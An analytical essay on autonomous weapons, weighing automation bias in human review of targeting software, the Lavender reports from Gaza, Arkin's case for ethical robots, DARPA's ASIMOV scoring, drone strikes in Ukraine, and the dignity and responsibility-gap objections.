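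A different Ukrainian interceptor shows that a system can be fast and still require human approval. According to *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, the developer automated 95 percent of the process from launch to destruction, but the operator still selects the target and gives the command to attack. The ministry says the system passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region but doesn't give a success rate.

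This works partly because the common Russian attack drone, the Geran, is slow and often has to cross hundreds of kilometres of Ukraine. At roughly 180 km/h it needs more than an hour to cover 200 kilometres, so a person who can follow it on the shared air-defence map has time to approve an interception. But that time is shrinking. RUSI reports that Russia is again flying Gerans low, where they are harder to intercept, and is experimenting with jet-powered ones that may pass before an interceptor can climb to them. The case for firing without individual approval is therefore good in the last seconds of a defence, but much weaker when the defenders have tracked a drone for half an hour.

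### Why people accept a wrong answer

Supervision can also fail when a person is at the console. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles made errors, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. The case is a serious warning about supervised air defence, because a computer can mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone or missile. Supervised air defence is otherwise one of the easiest uses of autonomy to accept, since incoming drones have no crew.

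Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a computer's advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more, each giving them seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer. In most of these ten rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and whether participants read that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in testing.

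Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least background in AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. People who had done well during practice also switched less. This suggests that a short course on AI could make operators more willing to defer to the software, unless the course also teaches them where the software fails. But a person who changes a wrong answer on good advice is using the software properly, so these rates are not error rates.

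Kahn and colleagues separated the errors in a 2026 study. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

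The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the civilians. These figures are doubtful because their totals are about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice, and around half of that advice was correct, so the count seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate distrust of the AI from participants' confidence in their first answers.

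Trusting a system too little can also get people killed. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner carrying 290 people in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

The cadets' results are encouraging for training better operators, but they don't prove that training made the difference. The cadets had volunteered, were better at the task in practice, and answered three years after the civilians. They did pay attention to reliability, switching 8.5 percent of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

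Combat is likely to be harder on operators than the experiment was. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a person using Avengers sees a vehicle that the software has already marked. The experiment also didn't measure what people miss when the software fails to mark a target. Ukraine's ministry claims that the newer system described by Janes detects 70 percent of all targets in real time. If so, someone who looks only at its detections would miss the other 30 percent. Better software may even make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

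If 5 percent of Avengers' 12,000 weekly detections were wrong, reviewers would face 600 errors a week. They would approve about 50 of them if they accepted wrong answers as often as the cadets did, and about 109 if they did so as often as the civilians. Review would then remove most of the errors but let through about 7 to 16 a day. If the reviewers approved everything, all 600 would get through.

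### The reports from Gaza

The best-known allegation that human control existed only in name concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used software called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must examine each target independently.

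The military replied by describing what its rules require, which doesn't fully answer the officers' allegation about what they did in practice. But the officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't check their accounts. The Cipher Brief treats rubber-stamping in Gaza as fact but offers no evidence for it. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, consider the early reports that decisions took seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

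They say this in a footnote, so it is hardly a full rebuttal, and it wouldn't necessarily make the practice better. Suppose a commander sets the threshold for accepting a name at a software rating of 80 percent instead of 95 percent. If the ratings are accurate, a name that only just passes is wrong one time in five instead of one in 20. An analyst who spends an hour on the file may still not catch the mistake if the file contains only the evidence the software used. In that case people do control the killing, but the important decision is the threshold, which a commander sets long before anyone looks at a name.

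### Make control real, or delegate openly

If approval is often a formality, an army could make the review more meaningful by limiting how many targets a reviewer may approve in a shift and having reviewers give their own answer before they see the software's. Kahn and colleagues cite research that the best protection against automation bias is to make people verify the output independently. The army could also mix known false targets in with the real ones. If reviewers approve 30 of 100 false targets, their commander knows that the review is failing and can slow it down before they approve an attack on a real bus.

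These measures cost money. More importantly, some targets will escape while a reviewer is looking at them, and some of those will later kill people. A commander with a missile launcher on his screen may reasonably find a ten-minute delay intolerable. But he can send the launcher to a reviewer at once and leave a parked lorry until later, so he doesn't have to set one time limit, whether ten minutes or a few seconds, for every target.

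The other response is to delegate to machines openly. The Cipher Brief argues that accountability can't rest on an operator's "final click under fire", and that it may sometimes be more ethical to admit that people can't keep pace. It proposes that armies write down, for each type of mission, whether people are in, on or out of the loop, and what the army gives up by that choice. Armies would require human approval of each attack when decisions are slow and the stakes are high, and use supervised autonomy for fast defence.

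Openly delegating decisions to software has an advantage over sham human review. An officer who believes a reviewer will catch the software's mistakes may give it a large area and a loose description of the target. If he knows nobody will check, he has a reason to choose a smaller area, a shorter time and a narrower class of targets. Sham review also leaves the reviewer to take the blame for decisions she never had time to make.

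But supporters of open delegation often overlook that if people can't control attacks at a certain speed, perhaps the army should attack more slowly instead of handing the attacks over to machines. To justify delegation, they have to show that the army needs the speed and that the machine will attack lawfully without further human judgment. Admitting that people aren't in control makes those claims easier to check, but it isn't evidence for them.

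Supporters of full autonomy can often justify it in the last seconds of defence against drones, because the defenders don't choose the speed of the attack and waiting for a human decision may kill the people they are protecting. Defenders can also keep friendly aircraft out of a defined zone, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the risk of shooting one down, as Patriot systems have done. An army should openly delegate these interceptions to the machine, with limits on area and time and a person who can shut the system down.

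In most attacks on ground targets found by software, the attacker sets the pace, civilians may be nearby, and a delay usually means that a vehicle gets away. Here an army should have people properly review each target, and hold fire when they can't do so in time. The difficult exception is a front where jamming cuts every link and an enemy column is about to overrun a position. Nobody can review anything there after launch, so the army has to decide beforehand whether it trusts a machine to tell the column from everyone else on the road.

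## Whether a machine can judge whom it may kill

An army that sends an autonomous weapon beyond the reach of its radio has to trust the weapon to attack the right people with nobody checking. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a 2010 article, argued that machines could one day deserve this trust more than soldiers do. Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army has funded his research. In steps, the argument runs:

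1. Soldiers often break the laws of war because they are afraid, angry or exhausted.
2. Machines are never afraid, angry or exhausted.
3. Machines could eventually recognise lawful targets at least as well as soldiers do.
4. So machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

People who repeat the argument often leave out the third premise, but the argument fails without it. A weapon that cannot feel anger can still kill civilians, as landmines kill farmers.

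Arkin claims less than some of his supporters do. In *Ethical Robots in Warfare*, he writes that robots could "ultimately" behave more humanely than people, and he calls "ultimately" the key word. He says that robots which can't be held to the same laws as people should stay off the battlefield. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, from 2013, he expects success "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow situations where the machines work beside soldiers. He also supported a moratorium on deploying them until they met international standards, but added that if machines came to protect civilians better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

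### Why soldiers break the law

Arkin's main evidence for the first premise is a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office, based on a survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging their property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60 percent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Respondents who were very angry were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those who were not.

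These answers are disturbing, but they are mostly about physical abuse, property damage and attitudes. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, cites the same report's finding that 4 percent of soldiers and 7 percent of marines admitted physically harming noncombatants when it wasn't necessary. None of these figures measures how often soldiers shot people they had no right to shoot, or how many of those shootings anger caused. Autonomous drones would not stop soldiers from kicking prisoners, because nobody was considering using drones as guards.

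Arkin also lists causes of war crimes that have little to do with emotion, such as unclear orders, weak leadership, poor training and pressure to produce a high body count. His list of reasons why people kill civilians includes genocide, looting and the calculation that it will help win the war. A government that has decided on a massacre doesn't need angry soldiers, and replacing soldiers with machines would remove the people who might refuse. Arkin wants robots to be able to refuse unlawful orders, but a government planning a massacre would presumably disable that ability.

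Emotion also holds soldiers back. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, of whom only 15 percent had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80 percent had the opportunity. Historians have disputed this figure, but if it is even roughly right, many soldiers are reluctant to kill, and that reluctance must sometimes protect people who shouldn't be shot. The first premise is therefore true of many crimes, but nobody knows whether taking all emotion out of combat would prevent more civilian deaths than it caused.

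### What a machine gains from having no fear

The second premise is true of any machine in service, and its most useful consequence is that the machine has more time to identify a target. A soldier who waits until he is certain may be killed, but a robot can hold its fire, or move closer to find out whether a boy's gun is a toy, and risk only damage to itself.

But a remotely controlled robot can wait just as long before firing, because its operator is out of danger too. Autonomy also removes the operator's anger and tiredness, and Arkin is right that drone crews have made terrible mistakes from the safety of an office. Still, remote control can prevent most of the shots that soldiers fire too early out of fear, without letting software choose the targets.

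A robot has no instinct of self-preservation, but its owner still has a financial reason to protect it. If robots that wait are destroyed more often, an army paying $230,000 for each may set them to fire sooner. A small one-way drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts, and its owner loses it whether or not it finds a target.

Arkin hopes that machines will also avoid "scenario fulfilment", which means fitting new information into what one already expects. He thinks it contributed to the shooting down of the Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes. But Wood acknowledges that robots can pick up human biases from their programming or training. If nearly every pickup truck in the training pictures carried fighters, the software may classify men in the back of a pickup as fighters partly because of the truck.

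### Surrender, a rifle and a speeding car

The third premise is the most doubtful. Arkin himself named two unsolved problems in 2013: telling targets apart on the spot, and recognising people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or surrendering.

Image recognition could probably identify a surrender when a fighter drops his rifle and raises both hands in good light. But a fighter with a shattered arm can't raise his hands, and if he lies still beside his rifle, he may look like a sniper. If an army programmed its drones to spare anyone with raised hands, enemy soldiers would soon learn to raise their hands whenever they heard a drone and pick up their rifles when it had gone. They could try the same trick on a human soldier, but he can disarm them and take them prisoner, while a drone that is mostly warhead can only attack them or let them go.

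Suppose a boy of about twelve is carrying a rifle along a road. A machine could detect the rifle more easily than it could tell why he has it. The law may allow an attack on him if he is taking part in the fighting, but not if he is bringing his father's gun home, and the two cases could look identical from the air. Even if he is fighting, many soldiers would let him go if they safely could, although the law doesn't oblige them to. A machine that perfectly applied only the legal rules would attack him. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, and this case shows why someone might hold that view. An army could forbid its weapons to attack anyone who looks like a child, but that would protect children only until the enemy noticed and armed more of them.

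The human alternative looks much worse at a checkpoint. A nineteen-year-old soldier sees a car 100 metres away, coming at 50 kilometres an hour and not slowing down. He has about seven seconds. The driver may have a bomb, bad brakes or no idea what the soldier's hand signals mean. The soldier probably doesn't spend those seconds weighing the value of the driver's life. He is more likely to be thinking of the last car bomb and doing what he was drilled to do. Few soldiers at checkpoints are the calm, experienced officers that defenders of human judgment often have in mind.

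A machine that fired whenever its software reported a threat wouldn't necessarily do better than a frightened teenage soldier. Suppose one in every 1,000 cars that fail to slow down carries a bomb, and the software recognises 99 percent of the bombs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other cars. Out of 1,000 cars, it will almost certainly flag the one with the bomb, but also about ten without one. A weapon that fired at every flagged car would be wrong about ten times out of eleven, even though its maker could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy. Where real threats are rare, even very good recognition is a poor reason to fire. This doesn't count in the soldier's favour, since he may well flag far more than 1 percent of innocent drivers.

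Arkin's robot could avoid the problem by letting the car reach it, but a concrete barrier could also avoid it if a soldier watched through a camera from somewhere safe.

### The order Ramos gave

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), his essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a 27-hour firefight in the Khowst mountains in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place, wounding two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

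Ramos concludes that armies should keep people in charge of decisions to kill. This is surprising, because the officer in the story was experienced and had elite troops, air support and radio, yet still got it wrong. On its face, the story is better evidence for Arkin. It may well be a case of scenario fulfilment, since everyone on the ridge expected the enemy and mistook movement for the enemy.

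But a machine might have made the same mistake. All the information Ramos had pointed the same way, so software working from the same intercepts and sightings would probably have chosen the same target, and faster. To avoid the mistake, it would have needed information he lacked, such as the exact position of every Ranger. Ramos accepts that a system which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that would be a decision-support system, and whether to give the order would still have been his decision. His mistake also didn't come from fear or anger, so Arkin's point about emotion hardly applies to it.

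Ramos is more persuasive about where the machines might work. He thinks autonomous weapons may be suitable for high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor. A street in a ruined city is full of burned-out vehicles and people moving unpredictably, and a child crouching at the roadside may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he thinks more data could never change that. His experience can't establish that the limit is permanent, but it shows how much a soldier has to infer about other people's intentions before firing. Arkin's focus on narrow situations puts him fairly close to Ramos in practice.

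### How many lives is a howitzer worth?

Even a weapon that recognised every person and object correctly would have to comply with the rule of proportionality, which compares civilian harm with military gain, though the two have no common unit. Suppose an enemy howitzer stands next to a farmhouse, and there is a 30 percent chance that four people are inside. If a strike would kill everyone in the house, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Software can calculate this, and may estimate the probability better than a tired officer would.

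The weapon can't calculate how many deaths destroying the howitzer is worth, because the law sets no rate. The value of destroying it also depends on things no camera can detect. It matters a great deal if the howitzer is about to shell a town, and very little if it has run out of ammunition or the enemy is withdrawing tonight. An army could program in its own limit, such as two expected deaths per howitzer, but the weapon would then be applying a judgment some officer made months earlier about howitzers in general.

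Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, thinks this kind of objection applies a double standard. He argues that people can't turn their moral judgments into rules because those judgments are inconsistent, both within one person and between people, and that critics demand from machines a consistency soldiers have never shown. He has a point. If one officer would accept one death to destroy the howitzer and another would accept three, a written limit of two may be no worse than either officer's judgment, and lawyers can at least review it before anyone is killed. But an officer who learns that the howitzer has no shells left can change his mind, whereas a written limit allows only for what its writers foresaw. They could add ammunition to the rule, but they would then have to decide how many deaths to accept for destroying an empty howitzer.

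Arandjelović also discusses Burri, a philosopher who avoids the difficulty. She argues that a machine doesn't need sophisticated moral judgment if a conscientious commander sends it only where simple conditions are enough to make an attack permissible. A warship on an empty sea is the obvious example, because with no civilians nearby there is nothing to weigh against the military gain. Arandjelović finds this needlessly limiting, but it is by far the most practical of the three proposals, and it leaves the moral judgment to the commander.

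### What ASIMOV tries to measure

The Pentagon has paid for research on whether anyone can measure such abilities. DARPA (2024), its advanced research agency, announced contracts with seven organisations for a programme called ASIMOV. The programme aims to score numerically how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. It doesn't build weapons or write their software. According to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, the programme runs for 24 months in two phases.

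The standard in DARPA's *ASIMOV* programme is "military operational values" rather than ethics in general. The programme's page defines these as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide military personnel in their operations. Following the commander's intent is a key part of the work, so a system might presumably score well partly by doing what a commander wants. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

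Kitware, one of the seven contractors, has since helped to develop a test that shows how such scoring can work. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) starts from five principles, including reliability and traceability, and breaks them down into 135 things that a computer can check in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a vehicle. Each check gets an "ethical difficulty" from 0 to 100. In the paper's example, the difficulty of detecting a vehicle depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, and the easiest of the four conditions sets the score. A drone that finds a vehicle through thick fog from 6,000 metres at noon on a dry day therefore earns only about 10 points.

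That rule is deliberately cautious, but a drone's score can rise when it fails a check. A group of checks gets the lowest score among those the drone passed. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes all its checks on the first run and scores 30. On the second run it fails the easiest check, which drops out of the calculation, and its score rises to 50. A general who looked only at the score would think the drone had improved, but a careful reader would notice the failure because a separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 percent.

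Rain makes a vehicle harder to see, but it doesn't make it harder to judge whether destroying the vehicle is worth the lives of the people beside it. The test can also vary the number of bystanders, which is closer to a moral question, but in the demonstration the drone only had to find and report objects such as a mobile radar. Such testing is worth doing because a weapon that can't find a radar in the rain shouldn't attack one. Passing would show that the weapon meets a condition for lawful use, but somebody else would still have to judge whether an attack is proportionate.

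### Evidence from the battlefield

Two reported attacks in Ukraine are among the few in which software appears to have chosen the target and people died. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which ten Ukrainian drones killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If everything in the area is a target, then whoever chose the area, not the software, distinguished soldiers from farmers.

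In the second attack, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, one of them a 19-year-old student. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and that its software then selected the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed and exploded nearby. L.A. Times' *U.N. warns of ‘moral red line’ on killer robots* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and that the people it killed had been sheltering. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the L.A. Times that the weapon had no antenna for a human pilot.

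The software in Zaporizhzhia may have recognised the tanks correctly. The deaths came from poor flying, the decision to attack a petrol station, and the lack of any check for people nearby. Better image recognition would not have fixed any of these problems. A pilot watching through a camera might have noticed the people and turned away, or might have had orders to hit the station regardless.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has claimed that today's AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a view that has put his company in dispute with the Pentagon. He knows the weaknesses of his company's models better than most outsiders, so his claim is an informed judgment, though not a measurement of any weapon. But large general-purpose models are very different from a small program trained to recognise tanks, and one may be reliable where the other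 isn't.

No public data compare how often machines and soldiers attack the wrong people under the same conditions. The success rates that CSIS collected in Ukraine measure how often drones hit the targets their operators chose, not how often they attacked the wrong people. Two deadly incidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate either, because nobody has published how many times similar drones found nothing lawful to attack and held off.

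Collecting good data would be slow. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong person in one of every 1,000 decisions. To show with 95 percent confidence that a machine does no worse, testers would need about 3,000 decisions without a mistake, since 0.999 multiplied by itself 3,000 times is about 0.05. The test situations would also have to resemble the war in which the army means to use the machine. On a dry range in Nevada, testers would learn little about how it would perform in a muddy village where the enemy has hung camouflage nets over tractors.

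Deception makes the comparison even harder. A decoy that fools one soldier may not fool the next, who stands somewhere else and has seen decoys before, but if a tractor with a pipe mounted on it fools one drone into identifying it as a gun, it will probably fool every drone that runs the same software. Drones could therefore make fewer mistakes than soldiers in an ordinary month and then attack forty tractors in one morning. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that machine-learning systems respond to so many features of their surroundings that their makers can't easily list in advance what might trigger them.

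### Better than which soldier?

Even if someone collected the data, people would still disagree about how well the machine must perform. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* reads Arkin as requiring only that it perform better than the average soldier. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin himself says it should outperform soldiers in avoiding civilian casualties. Anderson and Waxman, who also defend the weapons, are quoted in Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War* as holding that what matters morally is whether something behaves consistently in a certain way and to a specified level of performance.

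The fair comparison is between the machine and whatever the army would otherwise use. The average soldier seems a fairer standard than the best soldier, because no army consists only of its best soldiers and nobody thinks an army must keep the rest at home. But an army that has software good enough to pick targets could also have a person check the software's choices, so the alternative to full autonomy may be the same software with a human check rather than a soldier alone.

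Suppose soldiers working alone choose a wrong target 10 times in 1,000, and the software does so 6 times. If a person reviewed each of the software's choices and accepted wrong advice only as often as the West Point cadets did in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, about 0.5 of the 6 mistakes would get through. Reviewers in a war would probably do worse, and they would also reject some lawful targets. But they could accept wrong advice several times as often as the cadets did and still improve on the software alone.

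So a machine should act alone only if it outperforms a person using the same machine, not just a soldier without it. Full autonomy is most likely to meet that standard where nobody can review anything in time.

### If the machine is so good, why must it kill?

Wood argues against lethal robots by accepting their supporters' claims about them. If a robot aims better than any sniper, never panics and can risk being shot, Wood reasons, it could stop an enemy soldier by hitting him in the leg. A soldier who can't fight is a casualty whether he is dead or alive, so killing him would add nothing to the victory. An army that could win by wounding but built a robot to kill would be causing death for no military purpose.

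Article 35 of Additional Protocol I forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". The same idea led states to ban exploding bullets in 1868, because they reasoned that an army only needs to disable its enemies. Lawyers call this idea the principle of necessity. Wood uses necessity as a limit on harm, whereas the German generals at Nuremberg pleaded it as an excuse. On Wood's view, an autonomous weapon designed to kill probably violates the principle if a non-lethal one would be as effective, and Article 36 requires the state to find out first.

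Supporters who answer that the robots aren't that accurate give up much of Arkin's case for them. Wood's argument is clever in this respect, but it has weak points. A bullet in the thigh or the belly kills plenty of people, and a wounded man can still fire a rifle. Many lawyers also hold that an army may attack enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers. Wood replies that the attack must still serve a military purpose, and that his objection concerns the design of weapons, not how soldiers choose whom to shoot. That distinction is probably not enough to defend his objection. A rifle doesn't become an illegal weapon because its owner aims at the chest, so Wood needs the aiming program to count as part of the weapon's nature.

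He concedes that if lethal machines turned out to fight better, necessity alone wouldn't forbid them. For missiles and other explosives, whose force can't be reduced, he suggests that the machine ask a person's permission before using deadly force. He would also let that person give blanket permission in advance, which brings back most of the autonomy he set out to remove.

The objection fits an imagined robot marksman much better than the weapons armies are buying. A $400 drone explodes against its target, so it can't aim for a knee. Wood argues that small drones with light guns might be cheaper to use than $117,000 missiles. Perhaps they would be, but armies have since found that lethal exploding drones are cheaper still.

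### Killed by something that cannot know it

Now suppose that the machine is accurate. It attacks only people whom the law allows it to attack, and fewer bystanders die than if soldiers had done the job. Some critics would still object. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, describes human dignity as one of the major arguments against these weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, are among its best-known defenders. One way to set it out is this:

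1. Whoever decides to kill a person owes it to that person to recognise that a human life is at stake.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is can do this.
3. No machine understands what a life is.
4. So a machine's decision to kill wrongs the person killed, even if he is a lawful target.

The obvious reply is that killing a man with an artillery shell does not respect his dignity either, and few people think a shell with better information about him would protect it more. Defenders of the argument answer that a gunner or an officer, who could understand what he was doing, made the decision to kill. They say that when an autonomous weapon kills a man, someone has decided to launch it, but nobody has decided that this man should die.

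The argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity because no human decides to kill each particular person is weaker when the target is a military position. An officer who shells a trench decides to attack a position held by enemy soldiers, without deciding about any particular man in it. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench makes the same decision. If the second killing violates human dignity, it is hard to see why the first doesn't. The argument is stronger when a weapon sorts individuals, for example by flying over a crowded street and picking out some people as fighters because of how they look or move. Shells don't sort people, and when soldiers do, at least one human being has looked at another and concluded that he may be killed.

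In *Robots and Respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow finds the foundations of the claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a ban. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, rejects all objections that rest on the machine not being human, including the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who suffers psychologically and risks his own life. That claim seems too strong, since it would also condemn a calm artillery officer twenty kilometres behind the front.

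Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made a related argument in 2015 about acting for the right reasons. As Arandjelović summarises it, following Burri, a decision can be correct in every respect and still morally deficient because nobody made it for the right reason. Acting for a reason requires beliefs or desires, and something that runs on algorithms has neither. People do care about reasons when humans act. A soldier might feel nothing for anyone and enjoy killing, but obey every order and happen to receive only lawful ones. He would never kill the wrong person, but most of us would still not want him in the army.

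Burri replies that this soldier is a bad comparison. The soldier is dangerous, and only his superiors' good orders keep him harmless, whereas the imagined machine never goes wrong. She also thinks that failing to act for good reasons is a fault only in someone capable of having them. Arandjelović goes further. He doubts that soldiers usually kill for the right reasons, since few of them understand the justice of the war they are in. He also thinks machines can have reasons, because a reason is just a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether stored in neurons or in software. That definition is too broad. A thermostat's representation of the temperature makes it switch on the heating, but nobody would say the thermostat has a reason to heat the house.

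A simpler reply is that the reasons belong to the commander. She sends the weapon to stop an attack on a town, which is as good a reason as any soldier has. But her reason applies to the strike as a whole, not to the choice of this man over the one next to him. The argument from dignity relies on the same gap, so both arguments depend on whether an army owes each person it targets an individual decision. If it does, much ordinary artillery fire is also wrong, and if it doesn't, neither argument rules out an accurate autonomous weapon.

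Anyone who thinks the army owes its targets a human decision must also explain who would be harmed by requiring one. Suppose soldiers would kill 100 bystanders in a campaign and accurate machines would kill 20. If the army used soldiers, 80 more bystanders would die to protect the dignity of people who are mostly enemy fighters, which is very hard to defend to the bystanders' families. Having a person confirm what the machine has found is much easier to defend, because it might also protect the bystanders while still giving each target a human decision. Burri, who defends the weapons, agrees that when a soldier with a just cause faces very little risk, it is morally best if he feels the weight of the decision and kills with empathy.

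In August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines. Ryan Jenkins, one of the three philosophers who made the argument from right reasons, told the L.A. Times that the Bakhmut test had already crossed it. If he and the defenders of dignity are right, making the machines more accurate or cheaper doesn't remove the objection, which is to a machine selecting the victim. But their arguments apply only when the targets are people. A munition that dives at an unstaffed radar in an empty desert violates nobody's dignity, so these arguments can support a ban on machines that select people, but not a ban on every autonomous weapon.

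## Who answers for a wrongful killing

However accurate armies make autonomous weapons, some of them will kill people they should have spared. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article, that nobody could fairly take the blame for such a killing, and that this is enough to make the weapons wrong to use. In steps:

1. An army may kill in war only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
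2. The programmer can't, because the machine makes choices that nobody programmed or could have predicted.
3. The commander can't, because she sent the machine out but didn't choose its victim.
4. The machine can't, because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no one else to blame.
6. So an army may not use such a machine.

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. Sparrow was writing about future machines that would learn from experience and act for their own reasons. Today's drones are much simpler, so their defenders can accept his argument but deny that it applies yet.

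### An ambulance taken for a truck

Suppose an army sends a drone with no radio link along a dirt road to destroy enemy supply trucks. The drone misclassifies an ambulance with mud over its red cross as a supply truck and destroys it, killing the driver, a nurse and a patient.

The developer had tested the software on 2,000 vehicles. It mislabeled 20 of them, all ambulances, as trucks. The software was therefore right about 99 percent of the vehicles but wrong about one in ten of the 200 ambulances. The developer put the overall accuracy in the summary and the error rate for ambulances in an appendix.

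| | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The area and the orders | Asked whether ambulances used the road |
| Commander | That enemy trucks used the road and that the drone made occasional mistakes | Picked another road, or used a drone with a link |
| Developer | That the software failed on ambulances | Fixed it, or put the warning on the first page |
| Approving official | That the software was 99 percent accurate | Asked for the results by type of vehicle |
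| State | All of this, but in different offices | Paid for the link, and required someone to read the appendix |

Any of them could have prevented the deaths, but only the developer knew about the problem, and the developer didn't know about the road.

### Sparrow's premises

Sparrow supports the first premise by saying that an army owes even its enemies someone who accepts responsibility for killing them. But some deaths in war are nobody's fault. If a shell has a flaw that no inspector could have found and lands on a farmhouse, there may be no one to blame, and few people think that this makes artillery wrong. A defender of Sparrow can answer that the shell malfunctioned, whereas the drone worked as built and picked the wrong victim. That difference is real, though it probably matters less to the victims than to philosophers.

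The second premise is false in the ambulance case. The developer couldn't have predicted this attack on this road, but knew the drone would hit ambulances. The owner of a vicious dog can't predict whom it will bite either, and we still blame him for leaving the gate open. Sparrow's argument is stronger when a developer has clearly warned the army, because the army then takes over the risk.

Critics usually attack the third premise by arguing that commanders accept the risk when they deploy the weapon. If the commander knows roughly how often the drone makes mistakes, she can answer for taking that risk. If she has no idea what it will do, launching it over a road that civilians use is already reckless. Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't bear full responsibility for what they do. The comparison weakens his argument, since almost everyone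 readily blames the adults who send children to fight.

But accepting a risk isn't always wrong. Suppose one flight in 100 meets an ambulance, and one in ten of those flights destroys it. The chance that a given flight destroys an ambulance is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. A commander who knew this and had an important target might reasonably launch. If the flight does destroy an ambulance and kills three people, she has done nothing wrong, even though they had every right to live.

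The official who approves the drone is in a different position, which Sparrow largely leaves unaddressed. If the army flies it 10,000 times, he can expect it to destroy about ten ambulances. He can't know which ones, but he can be nearly certain there will be some. So a death can be a predictable result of his decision to field the weapon even if no single launch was likely to cause it, and he can answer for it.

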